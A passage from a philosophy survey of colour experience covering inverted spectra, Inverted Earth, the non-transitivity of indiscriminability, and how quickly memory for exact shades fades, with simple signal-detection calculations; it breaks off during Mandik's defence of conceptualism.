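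Speaks imagines a man staring at an evenly lit wall. The feel of his experience keeps changing, from the way red things look to the way green and then blue things look, yet the wall seems to him a constant yellow throughout. Speaks thinks this is plainly impossible, so there must be some fixed connection between what an experience represents and how it feels, at least over short periods. He also argues that the connection can't hold for a few days and then change. Suppose Ana's experiences of turquoise feel one way on Monday and another way on Friday, and that four days is the shortest period in which such a change can happen. An experience of turquoise on Wednesday would have to feel like both Monday's and Friday's, because it is less than four days from each, so she can't have one. Speaks argues that her colour experiences in the middle of the week would have to represent no colour at all,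 which he also finds impossible. He allows one possible exception. If some changes in feel are too small for anyone to notice even in principle, a long series of them might take Ana from Monday's feel to Friday's.

Speaks extends the claim from one person to two by imagining someone who lives long enough to be exactly like Ana in every relevant respect at one stage and exactly like Ben at another. If experiences with the same content must feel the same throughout one life, they feel the same at both stages, and therefore in Ana and Ben. He notes that this step would fail if content depends on evolutionary history, because a person's ancestry cannot change during their life.

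Memory is a further difficulty if the argument rests on Byrne's premises. Ben does not remember being Ana. If memory is among the relevant respects, a person who is exactly like Ben at the later stage will not remember the earlier stage either, and so could not notice a difference between the two stages. If the long-lived person does remember the earlier stage, that person differs from Ben in functional organisation, and a functionalist may ask whether the difference affects how turquoise looks. Only someone who already believes that memory makes no difference to how things look can safely take this step. Speaks's own argument doesn't depend on anyone noticing a difference, but it works only if the rule holds across a whole life, and he supports that with the argument about the days in between.

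Even if Speaks is right, his conclusion may not help functionalists. He thinks that functionalist theories of content allow cases as impossible as the man and the wall. On one such theory, an experience represents whichever colour it reliably varies with. Suppose green things sometimes give a person the experience we have of green and sometimes the one we have of red. Neither experience then varies reliably with any colour, so on this theory neither represents one. If the person watched a screen turn from yellow to orange and then had the red-feeling experience, the screen would no longer seem to have any colour. Speaks finds that hard to believe. He also concludes from representationalism that a theory of content is false if two people could have inverted spectra and yet be alike in whatever determines content according to the theory.

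### Inverted Earth

Harman invented the planet Inverted Earth in 1982 to illustrate the idea that colour experience depends on a person's normal surroundings. Block (1990), in *Inverted Earth*, used it to argue for the opposite. Everything on this planet has the complementary colour to the one it has here, so the sky is yellow and grass is red. The inhabitants' colour words are switched too, so they call their yellow sky "blue". One night scientists put colour-inverting lenses in Ana's eyes, change the pigment of her skin and exchange her for her counterpart on Inverted Earth. The lenses cancel out the switched colours, so when she wakes up, the sky looks blue to her as usual. She agrees with her neighbours that it is "blue" and notices no change.

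At first Ana is wrong about the sky. But many philosophers accept Hilary Putnam's argument that what people's thoughts are about depends partly on their surroundings. For example, on a planet where the clear liquid in the lakes is not H₂O, the word "water" means that other liquid. Block argued that after enough years among yellow skies, Ana's experience of the sky will come to represent yellow. It will still feel as it always did, since she never notices a change.

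If so, two experiences can have the same phenomenal character but different contents, which refutes the claim that character and content are identical. Macpherson explains how a different comparison also threatens the weaker claim that Speaks put in symbols. On Earth, Ana's experiences of bananas represented yellow and felt the way seeing yellow things normally feels. Her experience of the sky now also represents yellow, but it feels the way seeing blue things used to feel, so the two experiences have the same content but different phenomenal characters.

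Dretske can deny that the content ever changes, because on his theory it depends on what natural selection designed the visual system to detect, and moving to Inverted Earth does not change that. The usual objection is Swampman, a creature that forms by chance in a swamp and matches a human molecule for molecule. It has no evolutionary history, so on Dretske's theory its states have no such content, and a representationalist would have to conclude that it feels nothing. *Inverted earth* (Speaks, 2009) describes similar problems with Tye's attempts to repair the theory. Tye first suggested that evolution fixes content for evolved creatures and present surroundings fix it for Swampman. Block replied with a case in which Swampman travels to Inverted Earth. Tye then proposed that humans and their swamp duplicates see in optimal conditions only without the lenses, so that both get colours wrong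 after the journey. Speaks asks whether this would work for a duplicate who first comes into being on Inverted Earth with the lenses already in place.

*On the Asymmetry between Twin Earth and Inverted Earth* defends the view that the content of experience stays constant, without relying on evolution. A visitor to Putnam's planet can see the unfamiliar liquid, but the lenses prevent Ana from seeing the colours of things, however much time passes. This seems a reasonable doubt about Block's story. However, Macpherson points out that if Ana's words and beliefs adapt to the new planet while her experiences don't, she will have badly mistaken beliefs about what she is experiencing. Speaks replies that beliefs about colour may get their content from colour experience, in which case the content of her beliefs would stay the same too. Bain, in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, thinks that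 defenders of the role of surroundings can overcome the problems whether they say the content changes or stays the same.

### Could memory hide the change?

The other response is to accept that the content changes and claim that the phenomenal character changes with it. On this view, the sky would gradually come to look yellow to Ana. To explain why she hasn't noticed, Tye and Lycan both suggested that her memories have changed as well. If surroundings determine the content of memories, she now remembers the skies of Earth as yellow, so she finds no difference when she compares them with the sky she sees now.

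Macpherson tests this by imagining a frequent flyer who moves quickly between the two planets, wears the lenses only on Inverted Earth, and keeps picturing the last sky throughout the journey. The difference would go unnoticed only if the image suddenly changed its character while the flyer was attending to it. Tye himself denies that such a change could go unnoticed within a single setting.

Bartlett's simpler objection, in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, is that the appeal to memory shows at most that Ana wouldn't have noticed if the sky had come to look yellow. It gives no reason to think the sky did come to look yellow. Tye also argued that people rebuild remembered images from their present concepts, more as if making a sketch than fetching a photograph. Bartlett accepts this, but replies that it is true only of human memory. A traveller with photographic recall would notice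 the change and say that the sky looked different, and something in that traveller's body would have to explain the remark. Lycan suggested that the change might be too slow for anyone to detect, and Bartlett similarly replies that a traveller with surgically improved vision would detect it. Tye eventually gave up the theory for another reason, which was that nobody could say what Ana's experience would be like halfway between blue and yellow.

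Bartlett seems right that those who say the way the sky looks has changed have the burden of proof. But the reply from memory matters for Shoemaker's definition of likeness, which relies on correct memory without explaining it. Ana believes the two skies are the same colour, and whether that belief makes her experiences of them alike depends on whether Tye is right about her memory.

### Memories that may match perceptions

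Memory provides a different test of the bolder version of representationalism, which implies that a memory with exactly the same content as a perception would feel exactly like it. The test is not normally possible because memories are much less detailed than perceptions, but Gottlieb argues that this may not be true of a few people's memories.

Gottlieb assumes that a representationalist should be able to point to a difference in content that helps explain a difference in feel. Fireworks seem to be right there when a person sees them, but not when the person remembers them. He calls this sense of direct presence "presentational character". Four differences in content might explain it: the memory represents the fireworks as past, it represents the person's experience of seeing them, it contains less detail, or it represents colours and shapes less exactly. He rejects the first because a thought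 can represent something as present without making it seem to be there. The second adds something to the memory's content, which doesn't explain why the fireworks seem less present, so only detail and exactness remain as possible explanations.

Gottlieb's evidence about detail comes partly from HK, a blind 20-year-old man with hyperthymesia, a rare condition in which people remember their own past extraordinarily well. In a study published in 2013, Ally, Hussey and Donahue asked HK about 80 dates in his life and checked his answers against facts from his family and public records. Asked about 19 March 2003, he recalled his therapy session, the spinach casserole he ate and the television programme he watched that night. Almost everything he said about the years from age 15 to 20 was correct, and about nine-tenths of the correct details were specific to the event. HK says he vividly re-experiences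 sounds and smells. Gottlieb's other case is Stephen Wiltshire, a British artist with savant syndrome, in which a person with a serious developmental disability has one outstanding ability. Wiltshire draws cities from memory, including the details of individual buildings, after a single helicopter flight over each.

Gottlieb infers the content of the memories from what these men can do, because nobody could draw the unique features of a palace façade from a memory that lacked them. He admits that neither man is known to remember everything he perceived, and claims only that their cases make an exact match in content between memory and perception psychologically possible, especially for recent and emotional events. He also argues that such memories feel different from perceptions, because HK can tell from the experience alone whether he is hearing fireworks or remembering them.

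David Bourget argued that mental images never represent exact colours, because people who picture a familiar stop sign can't pick out its exact red from a set of close samples. Gottlieb fairly replies that this is evidence only about people with ordinary memories, but his own cases are weak evidence about exactness. The interviews tested HK on what happened, not on whether he recalls the precise pitch of a voice. Wiltshire's drawings are better evidence about shapes, but he makes them bit by bit and may call up one building at a time. Gottlieb likewise suggests judging the content of HK's memory by combining all his reports of an event. But his argument needs a single memory experience that matches a single perception, and someone could consult a large store of memories in stages even if each act of remembering were much sparser than the original experience.

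Gottlieb also rejects his four explanations one at a time, although they might work together. A bare thought that fireworks are going off now doesn't make them seem present, but it has no sensory detail, and an experience that combined detail with presentness might succeed. A representationalist could say that perception has both and that even a perfect memory has only the detail. Gottlieb doubts that memories represent their objects as past at all, since pastness might belong to how a memory represents things, not what it represents, but he does not claim to have settled the matter.

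Lycan does not need that reply, because he compares experiences only within one sense and can treat memory as a separate kind of state. Tye and Dretske could restrict their claims in the same way, or they could let functional role contribute to phenomenal character, since seeing fireworks makes people look up and remembering them does not. The functional condition that Tye and Dretske already accept does not separate seeing from remembering as it stands, because a conscious memory is also available to belief and action. They would need to say which differences in role change how an experience feels, and two people who see the same colour may differ in some of those as well.

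## If two colours cannot be told apart, is the experience of them the same?

Shoemaker's qualitative states group together experiences that are exactly alike, and representationalists need to know when two experiences have exactly the same content. The obvious test in both cases is whether the person can tell the stimuli apart. Two stimuli are indiscriminable for a person who can't tell them apart in a given task, but indiscriminable colours may not produce the same experience. Someone may be unable to tell paint chip A from B, or B from C, yet still be able to tell A from C. If indiscriminable colours always produced the same experience, A and C would produce the same experience even though the person can tell them apart.

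Suppose chips A, B and C are all turquoise, with B very slightly bluer than A, and C very slightly bluer than B. Ana compares them in pairs. She cannot tell A from B, or B from C, but she can see that C is bluer than A. Let q(A) be the phenomenal character of her experience of A. If chips that she cannot tell apart always give her experiences with the same character, then

q(A) = q(B) and q(B) = q(C), so q(A) = q(C)

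But A and C look different to her. Exact sameness is transitive, so if one thing is the same as a second, and the second is the same as a third, the first is the same as the third. Matching, in the sense of being indiscriminable, seems not to be transitive, so it cannot be sameness of phenomenal character.

The problem directly affects Shoemaker's definition. Ana's experiences of A and B lead her to believe that those chips are the same colour, and her experiences of B and C lead her to believe the same of B and C. If such beliefs were enough for exact likeness, her experience of B would belong to the same qualitative state as her experience of A and also to the same state as her experience of C, although those two states are different. Morrison (2013), in *Anti-Atomism about Color Representation*, distinguishes this puzzle from the ancient one about how many grains make a heap, because small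 differences add up in the heap puzzle, while each step here seems to involve no difference.

### Three shades and a noisy signal

According to psychologists, matching isn't transitive because the visual system is noisy, meaning its response to the same chip varies at random from one look to the next. Morrison, in *Triangulating How Things Look*, lists some of the causes, such as chemical processes that change how much light the eye's detectors absorb and neural processes that scramble the signal on its way to the brain.

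Suppose A, B and C produce internal signals that average 0, 0.6 and 1.2, where one unit is the standard deviation of the noise (its typical size). On each trial Ana sees two chips and has to say which is bluer, guessing if necessary. She picks the one with the larger signal. The noise in the two signals is independent, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2, and her expected success rate is

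P(correct) = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the two averages and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For neighbouring chips d is 0.6 and she is right about 66% of the time. For A and C d is 1.2 and she is right about 80% of the time. If an experimenter counts two shades as discriminable when people get at least 75% right, a common convention, only A and C pass.

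So the failure of transitivity comes from setting a threshold on a scale. Ana could discriminate all three pairs if the threshold were 60%, and none if it were 90%. Moving the threshold doesn't remove the problem, because for any threshold between 50% and 100%, some longer series of closer shades will have neighbours she can't discriminate and ends she can.

The example also shows that failing to tell two shades apart is poor evidence that they affect a person in the same way. Ana may sincerely say that she sees no difference between A and B, but something in her is responding to one. She would get about 66 out of 100 trials right, whereas guessing would give her about 50, with a standard deviation of 5.

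The percentages do not show how Ana's experiences compare. Perhaps phenomenal character follows the signal from moment to moment. In that case A looks slightly different at each glance, and when Ana wrongly picks A as the bluer chip, she may be right about her experiences and wrong only about the chips. Perhaps character depends on the average signal over a second or so, and A and B look steadily but very slightly different. Or perhaps A and B look exactly the same, and the signal affects her guesses without affecting how anything looks. Morrison favours something like the second option for the way objects look. A plain wall seems to keep one colour although the experience of it flickers slightly, so he thinks the apparent colour depends on the pattern of flickering over time.

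### Goodman's repair and Dummett's doubt

Nelson Goodman accepted that matching is not transitive and used it to define a relation that is. In *The Structure of Appearance* (1951) he proposed that two appearances are the same when they match exactly the same things:

q(A) = q(B) if and only if, for every x, A matches x ↔ B matches x

By this test, all three of Ana's chips look different. A and B differ because C matches B but not A. B and C differ because A matches B but not C. The new relation must be transitive, because if A and B match all the same things, and B and C do too, then so do A and C.

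Michael Dummett objected in 1975 that Goodman's test makes far too many distinctions. He imagined someone whose sight is so coarse that they can distinguish only four positions. Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, illustrates this with a clock face. The observer can tell two hands apart only if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. However close together two hands are, a third hand can be just under 90 degrees from one and just over 90 degrees from the other, so the observer can tell it apart from only one of them. Goodman's test therefore gives this observer infinitely many apparent positions.

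Dummett also doubted, more generally, that appearances make sense. His example was a clock hand that moves too slowly for him to see it moving. After one second, and again after three, it seems to be where it was at the start. After four seconds he can see that it has moved from there, yet it does not seem to have moved since the first second or the third. He asked whether he was contradicting himself just by saying how it looked. If he was, there may be no exact way the hand looks at each moment, and Ana's experience of B may likewise have no exact phenomenal character.

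Morrison thinks Dummett's objection to Goodman's test is right but does not explain why the test fails. His explanation is noise. To show that A and B look different, Ana needs a third chip that she can discriminate from one but not from the other. With the 75% line, any chip with an average signal between about 0.95 and 1.55 works. But if B's average were 0.01 instead of 0.6, the third chip would have to lie between about 0.95 and 0.96, where her success rates against A and B would differ by roughly a fifth of a percentage point. Detecting that difference would take hundreds of thousands of trials. Morrison compares this to deciding whether a coin is biased, which takes more tosses the closer the coin is to fair. So, for any time limit, there are pairs of chips that Ana cannot show to look different in this way.

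That is a good objection to the claim that people can find out by introspection, with the help of extra chips, whether two things look exactly alike. Morrison says it may not apply to Goodman's own claim, which is about what makes two appearances the same. Two appearances might differ even if nobody had time to discover it. The objection therefore doesn't refute Goodman's definition, but anyone who accepts the definition must accept that experiences can differ in ways the person having them could probably never identify.

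### Is the series real?

Some philosophers deny that matching fails to be transitive. When Ana compares A with B on one occasion and B with C on another, B may not look the same both times, because a colour's surroundings affect how it looks and B has a different neighbour in each comparison. Frank Jackson and Howard Robinson both made this point in the 1970s. Diana Raffman returned to the subject in 2012 and built the point into her definitions. She calls two objects indiscriminable in a context if people always judge them the same when comparing them in that context, and discriminable if people always judge them different. A match between A and B in one context and between B and C in another therefore doesn't settle whether A and C match.

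The word "always" makes these definitions hard to apply to noisy judgements. Ana is right about A and C only 80% of the time, so by these definitions she is neither able nor unable to discriminate them. Morrison worries instead that the appeal to context proves too much. An experimenter can keep the lighting, the background and even the size of Ana's pupils constant, so that the only change is the replacement of the chip next to B with an almost identical one. If that always changes how B looks, presumably so does the flicker of a fluorescent lamp, and hardly anything looks the same from one moment to the next.

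Ana could also look at all three chips at once. Jackson accepted that transitivity would fail if A matched B, B matched C and A differed from C at a single moment, but he thought this was logically impossible. Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, makes the weaker claim that nobody has good reason to believe such a series exists. It seems a truism that if two patches look the same and one looks red, the other does too. But if thirty patches ran from red to orange and each looked the same as the next, the truism would imply that the orange patch looks red. Graff prefers to keep the truism and give up the series.

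In her most inventive argument, Graff returns to the coarse observer. She imagines a clock with a translucent red hand at twelve o'clock, a yellow one at two and a blue one at four. To this observer, the yellow hand is supposed to look to be in the same place as the red one, so that they appear as a single orange hand, and also in the same place as the blue one, so that they appear as a single green hand. But the red and blue hands look to be in different places, so the yellow hand would have to look to be in two places at once. Graff concludes that no such observer is possible, and that people with normal sight, who would differ from this observer only in degree, are not like that either.

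This argument works against anyone who thinks that hands in indiscriminable positions must look to be in the same position, but not against someone who says only that they don't look to be in different positions. Benj Hellie insisted on this difference, and it matters for Ana's chips too. "A and B don't look different to her" is a weaker claim than "A and B look the same to her", and only the stronger claim leads to the contradiction.

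Graff needs to explain why people think that neighbouring patches look the same if some of them do not. She suggests that things can look different without anyone noticing. You might not realise that a friend has lightened her hair until she tells you, but it looked different all along. Phillips, in *Indiscriminability and Experience of Change*, replies that you could have noticed the hair, whereas no amount of prompting will let you see the hour hand move in a few seconds. He adds that Graff's account sets no limit on how small a visible change can be, and that microscopes do more than help people notice what they could already see.

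Graff Fara's later article, *Phenomenal continua and the sorites*, contains a reply that Phillips takes seriously. In twenty seconds an hour hand moves a sixth of a degree. If that is too little to see, then a sweeping second hand, which covers the same angle in a thirty-sixth of a second, should look still for that long, but it never does. Phillips answers that what people experience in a very brief moment depends on what they experience over the longer stretch that contains it. In that thirty-sixth of a second they see the hand continuing a larger movement, without seeing exactly how far it has gone. If he is right, a change too small to see does not have to look like no change.

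Other critics defend the series more directly. De Clercq and Horsten (2004), in *Perceptual indiscriminability*, support Crispin Wright's proof that finite powers of discrimination make matching non-transitive. Chuard and Corry, in *Looks Non-transitive!*, point out that Graff's truism is compatible with a short series, since three neighbouring patches can all look red even if the first and third look different. They admit that this may not hold for more exact descriptions, such as "looks exactly the colour that patch 1 looks", and these are the descriptions that matter for sameness of phenomenal character.

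### Imprecise experiences

Hellie's *Noise and perceptual indiscriminability* (2005) offers another explanation of the chip case. Pelling's *Exactness, inexactness, and the non-transitivity of perceptual indiscriminability* (2008) summarises it as the view that indiscriminability is not transitive because colour perception represents colours inexactly. For example, suppose Ana's experience presents each chip's shade only as lying somewhere within a range one unit wide. A looks to be between 0 and 1, B between 0.6 and 1.6, and C between 1.2 and 2.2. Neighbouring ranges overlap, so neither neighbour looks definitely bluer than the other. The ranges for A and C do not overlap, so C looks bluer than A.

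In this model the three experiences have three different contents, so a representationalist can say without contradiction that they have three different phenomenal characters. Overlap is not transitive, but it is not a kind of sameness. This view seems to sacrifice the least while keeping both the series and the idea that experiences have definite characters.

It is harder to show that experience really is imprecise. Pelling thinks that Hellie has not established it, although he defends non-transitivity on other grounds. Noise alone does not show that experience is imprecise. Morrison gives the example of an erratic speedometer that can't be trusted to within five miles per hour but still shows exactly 60. In the same way, an unreliable visual system might present an exact shade each time and often get it wrong.

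Morrison denies that looking the same colour is transitive. He suggests that experience represents relations such as "the same colour as" and "darker than" first, and represents each thing's colour only through them. An experience could then represent chip A as the same colour as B, B as the same colour as C, and A as a different colour from C. Because these relations are inconsistent, the experience would not represent any of the chips as having an exact shade. This claim is about how the chips look, so it does not make sameness of phenomenal character non-transitive. In *Access, phenomenology and sorites*, Sebastian (2018) explicitly accepts that looking the same is not transitive but denies that the same follows for phenomenal character, because he distinguishes what an experience is like from a person's cognitive access to it. A functionalist who thinks an experience is conscious because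 it is available to belief will find that distinction hard to accept.

### Three ways to understand discrimination

All these arguments depend on what it means to tell two things apart. Farkas (2006), in *Indiscriminability and the sameness of appearance*, compares three answers. She asks what makes a hallucination of a teacup correspond to a particular real perception of one, and whether it is enough that the person can't tell them apart.

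The first conception, which she takes from Raffman, is that discriminating between two things means judging, on some evidence, that they are different. The second, which comes from Timothy Williamson, is that it means activating knowledge that they are different. The two conceptions give different results when someone makes a judgement that isn't knowledge. If Ana guesses that B is bluer than A and happens to be right, she has judged them different but doesn't know that they are.

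Williamson's conception makes the case of the three chips much less surprising. Not knowing that A and B differ is a kind of ignorance, and there is no reason to expect ignorance to be transitive. Ana can know that A differs from C without knowing which of them B differs from. Whether she knows that two things differ also depends on how they are presented to her. Two sticks, for example, may be easy to tell apart up close but impossible to tell apart from a distance. Williamson therefore proposed that two phenomenal characters are the same if and only if they are indiscriminable under every way of presenting them, so a single failure to tell them apart does not prove that they are the same.

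Farkas rejects both conceptions as definitions of the correspondence she seeks. Someone might see a teacup at one o'clock, completely forget it, and have a delirious experience of monsters at two. This person has no evidence that the two experiences differ, but they are obviously not alike. Stipulating a perfect memory doesn't help, because Farkas doubts that anyone could remember an exact shade well enough to compare it with a very similar one. The person could instead compare her hallucination with a perception that she only imagines having. But if she describes that perception as seeing an empty cup on a white cloth, the description fits many different experiences. If she describes it as one in which things appear just as they do now, she is relying on sameness of appearance, which the definition was supposed to replace.

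On the third conception, access discrimination, one situation is indiscriminable from another if everything the person knows in the first would also be true in the second. The person does not have to think about the second situation. Someone in Trafalgar Square who knows that she is facing a tall column can discriminate her situation from being in Kossuth Square in Budapest, which has no such column, even if she has never heard of Kossuth Square.

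Farkas accepts this conception only after several repairs. Someone in dreamless sleep knows so little that almost any experience would be compatible with what they know, so the test has to work in both directions and include only what the person knows by introspection. Thoughts such as "I am here" raise another problem. If the place helps determine what the thought is about, a person always knows something that would be false anywhere else, and no two situations are indiscriminable. Farkas therefore denies that surroundings determine the content of thoughts. She then speculates that the repaired test is equivalent to sameness of phenomenal character, and that sameness of character is the more basic idea.

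This is a problem for a functionalist who wanted a definition, because the test relies on knowledge that already depends on the exact character of the subject's experience. For example, someone who hears a sound can know that it is precisely this loud. It would also be awkward for functionalists who explain a state's content by what normally causes the state, since they think surroundings help to determine that content.

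### What a functionalist can use

A functionalist can do better by keeping the success rates instead of turning them into a yes or a no. Here are the expected rates for Ana's chips, where 50% is what she would get by guessing between two chips of the same shade:

| | Compared with A | Compared with B | Compared with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 66% | 80% |
| B | 66% | 50% | 66% |
| C | 80% | 66% | 50% |

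Let p(A, x) be Ana's success rate when she compares A with x. A functionalist can adapt Goodman's idea and say that shades A and B play the same part in Ana's discriminations if and only if p(A, x) = p(B, x) for every shade x, under the same viewing conditions. This relation is transitive because equality between numbers is. It also separates A from B without anyone having to decide what counts as a match, since Ana tells A from C 80% of the time and B from C only 66% of the time.

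A single failure to tell A from B carries much less information. Ana might fail because the light is poor, she is not paying attention or, if she sees the chips one after the other, she has forgotten the first. Even under ideal conditions, noise will often make her fail to distinguish shades that affect her differently. Shoemaker's definition can allow for this because it concerns what experiences *tend* to make people believe, and a tendency shows up over many comparisons.

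It still needs to be argued that a difference in the pattern makes a difference in phenomenal character. The different rows in the table show that A and B affect Ana's choices differently, but someone could hold that her experience of them is the same. A functionalist who individuates experiences by the whole pattern must reply that a difference in role is enough to make the experiences different, and must then accept Dummett's consequence that even a person with poor sight has an enormous number of slightly different experiences. It may be more reasonable to treat the pattern as evidence and allow that very small differences in it leave the experience unchanged.

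Identical patterns also don't prove that two people have the same experience. Spectrum inversion remains possible, because A and C can swap places in the table without changing any of the numbers.

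## What does it show that we forget exact shades within seconds?

Ana is holding two turquoise chips and can see that one is very slightly bluer than the other. If the shop assistant takes both away and brings one back a few seconds later, Ana may not know which one it is. She still knows that it is turquoise, and she would notice if it had turned orange, but she has forgotten the exact shade. The memory constraint is the finding that people can tell apart many more shades side by side than they can recognise after a delay. It became important in philosophy through a 1995 article by Diana Raffman.

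Shoemaker's definition of likeness already had trouble with experiences that people remember too poorly to compare, and the memory constraint suggests that people usually remember exact shades this poorly. His story about George is unaffected, because nobody needs a precise memory to notice that red things have begun to look green. Other philosophers have drawn larger conclusions from the same finding, and they disagree mainly about whether the detail disappears from memory or was never in the experience.

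### How much people lose, and how quickly

Raffman's evidence came largely from tests of identification, in which people meet one stimulus at a time and have to say which it is. Metzinger, in *Präsentationaler Gehalt* (1998), quotes her figures for hearing. Normal listeners can tell apart about 1,400 steps of pitch across the audible range but can recognise only about eighty categories of pitch. Even eighty is too high for most people, since strictly speaking only those with absolute pitch can identify a single note. For colour, Raffman cited the vision scientist Leo Hurvich, who wrote in 1981 that only about a dozen hues are usable when people must identify each one on its own. Halsey and Chapanis had published a count of identifiable hues in 1951.

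Raffman also quoted a general statement by the psychologists Burns and Ward that people can typically discriminate far more stimuli than they can categorise. Burns and Ward's own experiments, reported in *Categorical perception* (1978), tested how well people could name melodic intervals, in which one note follows another, and tell them apart. When the intervals differed by equal physical steps, trained musicians heard them in categories. When the experimenters adjusted the step size to each listener's performance, the musicians at first did better at the boundaries between categories than inside them, but this advantage largely disappeared with practice. Listeners without musical training showed no sign of natural categories. A person's score in such a test therefore depends a good deal on the procedure, and a low score doesn't directly measure how much the person hears.

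Identification is also harder than Ana's task of comparing a chip with one she saw a moment ago. De Fez, Pérez-Carpinell and colleagues (1998), in *Color memory matching*, studied something closer to her task. They split ten reference colours into two sets and had 50 people match each set, choosing from 200 colour chips on grey cards. With the reference colour in view, the average error was usually below one unit of CIELAB, a scale on which equal distances are meant to look roughly equal. Errors were generally larger when people matched from memory. They remembered orange best, and yellow, light green, blue and pink worst. The average colour they chose also varied with the delay, which was 15 seconds, 15 minutes or 24 hours.

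Memory for a colour can become less precise, so that repeated matches scatter more widely, or it can shift in a particular direction. Olkkonen and Allred (2014), in *Short-Term Memory Affects Color Perception in Context*, found both after only two seconds. Eight people judged which of two patches looked bluer, with the patches shown either together or two seconds apart. One patch was always one of three reference hues, which ran from yellowish green to bluish green. The delay made judgements less precise and pulled the remembered hues towards the middle of the range, so that the yellowest reference seemed less yellow and the bluest less blue. These shifts were small, though for some references they were large enough to see. Olkkonen and Allred suggest that as the memory of a patch becomes less precise, people rely more on what they know about the patches in general.

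Memories of colours can be pulled towards the middle of the range used in an experiment without being pulled towards the centre of a colour category, such as a typical green. *The effect of memory and context changes on color matches to real objects* (Allred and Olkkonen, 2015) lists several studies that found a drift towards category centres and several that found no systematic shift at all. In the paper's experiment, which resembled a visit to Ana's paint shop, students had a minute to memorise the colours of some painted cubes, spent ten minutes on a survey or homework, and then looked for each colour in a book of 1,022 paint chips. The delay made their matches more scattered and more biased, but a model that treats memory as simply a noisier version of perception accounted well for both effects. Random errors can look like a drift when the book's range of colours is limited, because people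 who remember a colour outside that range have to choose a chip nearer the middle.

Some evidence suggests that categories matter more once memory is involved. *Population Code Dynamics in Categorical Perception* describes experiments in which people saw hues one after another and found two hues from the same category harder to tell apart than two from different categories. A study that showed the hues at the same time found no such effect.

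According to Allred and Olkkonen, researchers broadly agree that memory for colour becomes more variable over the first few seconds and then levels off, though few have studied longer delays. De Fez and colleagues' result for delays of up to a day doesn't contradict this, because it concerns the average colour people chose, not how much their choices varied.

### Adding noise without changing the experience

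The same model of noisy signals that explained Ana's side-by-side comparisons can show how she might lose an exact shade although she saw it perfectly well. Suppose two chips produce internal signals whose averages are 1.5 units apart, with perceptual noise of one unit as before. When she sees them together, her expected success rate is

P(correct) = Φ(1.5 / √(1² + 1²)) ≈ 86%

Now suppose she sees the chips a few seconds apart. Each chip affects her just as it did before, with the same average signal and the same perceptual noise. But while she waits for the second chip, her memory of the first picks up additional random error with a standard deviation of two units, twice that of the perceptual noise. Her expected success rate becomes

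P(correct) = Φ(1.5 / √(1² + 1² + 2²)) ≈ 73%

An experimenter who requires 75% correct will report that Ana can tell these shades apart side by side but not after a delay. In the model, though, the delay doesn't change how she sees either chip, so failing the second test doesn't prove that the chips looked the same to her. Her score of 73% after the delay is also well above the 50% she would get by guessing, so she has kept some information about the first shade.

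This is close to how psychologists now think about visual memory. In *Representation and computation in working memory*, Bays, Schneegans and colleagues describe recalling a colour as an inference. Looking at a patch leaves the brain in a state that varies randomly each time, and the person later has to estimate which hue most likely produced it. Some states fit only a narrow range of hues and others fit a broad range, and people have some access to this difference. People asked to mark a range that should contain the colour they saw tend to mark a wider one when their best guess is further off.

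### Raffman's argument about concepts

Raffman used the memory constraint against conceptualism, understood here as the view that a person can consciously experience only what they have concepts for. Some of its defenders think that an experience could not justify a belief unless it involved concepts, as the belief does. Others want to explain all mental states in one way. The view should also appeal to functionalists, since concepts affect what people do. Someone with the concept of a dog, for example, can sort dogs from cats and draw conclusions about them. If experience never contains more than a person's concepts can express, functionalists who define experiences by their effects on belief will not leave much out.

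Colour is the standard difficulty. Gareth Evans asked in 1982 whether we understand the idea of having as many colour concepts as shades we can tell apart. Mandik (2011), in *Color-consciousness conceptualism*, notes that on one estimate people can tell apart around ten million colours, while English has only eleven basic colour words. He adds that the comparison is unfair, because people also build concepts out of phrases such as "slightly darker than the blue on the British flag".

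John McDowell answered Evans in 1994 by appealing to demonstrative concepts, which people express with words like "that shade" while looking at an example. Ana needs no name for the colour of her chip if she can think "I'd like the kitchen that shade". She can form as many of these concepts as there are shades she can see.

One objection is that these concepts do not always vary with experience. If Ana keeps pointing to the same wall while a fog clears, the shade she is pointing to stays the same but comes to look different to her. The more influential objection concerns memory. Many philosophers hold that people have a concept only if they can apply it again and recognise that it applies to the same thing. Mandik imagines choosing a paint chip, thinking "this colour", and then dropping the chip into a pile of very similar ones. Someone who can't say afterwards which chip it was seems to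 have pointed at a shade without acquiring a concept of it.

Philippe Chuard argued in 2006 that this requirement is too strong. He described a woman who has lost all memory of her own life, both short-term and long-term, but has kept her general knowledge. When she is shown a triangle, she can see that it is a triangle, but she can't recognise it as the shape she saw a moment ago, because she doesn't remember seeing it. She surely still has the concept of a triangle, so having a concept doesn't require recognising that one has met the same thing before.

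Mandik grants this, but thinks Raffman's argument can do without the requirement. It needs only the factual generalisation that, over a few seconds, people usually remember what they have applied a concept to. If Ana sees a red chip and then a blue one, she has no trouble telling that the colour has changed. Adapted to two neighbouring shades of turquoise that Ana can tell apart only when they are side by side, the argument runs:

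1. When Ana sees the two shades a few seconds apart, her experiences of them differ in phenomenal character.
2. If she had a concept of the first shade, she would be able to remember that shade a few seconds later.
3. She can't tell the second shade from the first after the delay, so she has not remembered the first.
4. So she had no concept of the first shade.
5. So she had an experience of a shade for which she had no concept, and conceptualism is false.

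The argument assumes that remembering is all or nothing, which the experiments don't support. In the worked example Ana picks the bluer chip 73% of the time, so the third premise is true only if that counts as not remembering. People can have a concept and still misapply it, as when someone mistakes a wolf for a dog at dusk, so Raffman's supporters would have to say how reliable Ana's recognition must be for her to have the concept. They could reply that with even closer shades her success from memory would fall to nearly 50%, and she would still do better with the chips side by side. That seems right, but then the argument applies best to the smallest differences, for which it is also hardest to show that the first premise is true.

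### Did the two shades look different?

Mandik defends conceptualism by rejecting the first premise. In the first version of his reply, the two chips look the same to Ana when she sees them a few seconds apart, because she experiences each one simply as light blue. When she sees them together, she also applies a comparative concept, "darker than", which makes her experience of one differ from her experience of the other. On this account, forgetting doesn't explain her failure after the delay, because there was no difference between the two experiences for her to remember.

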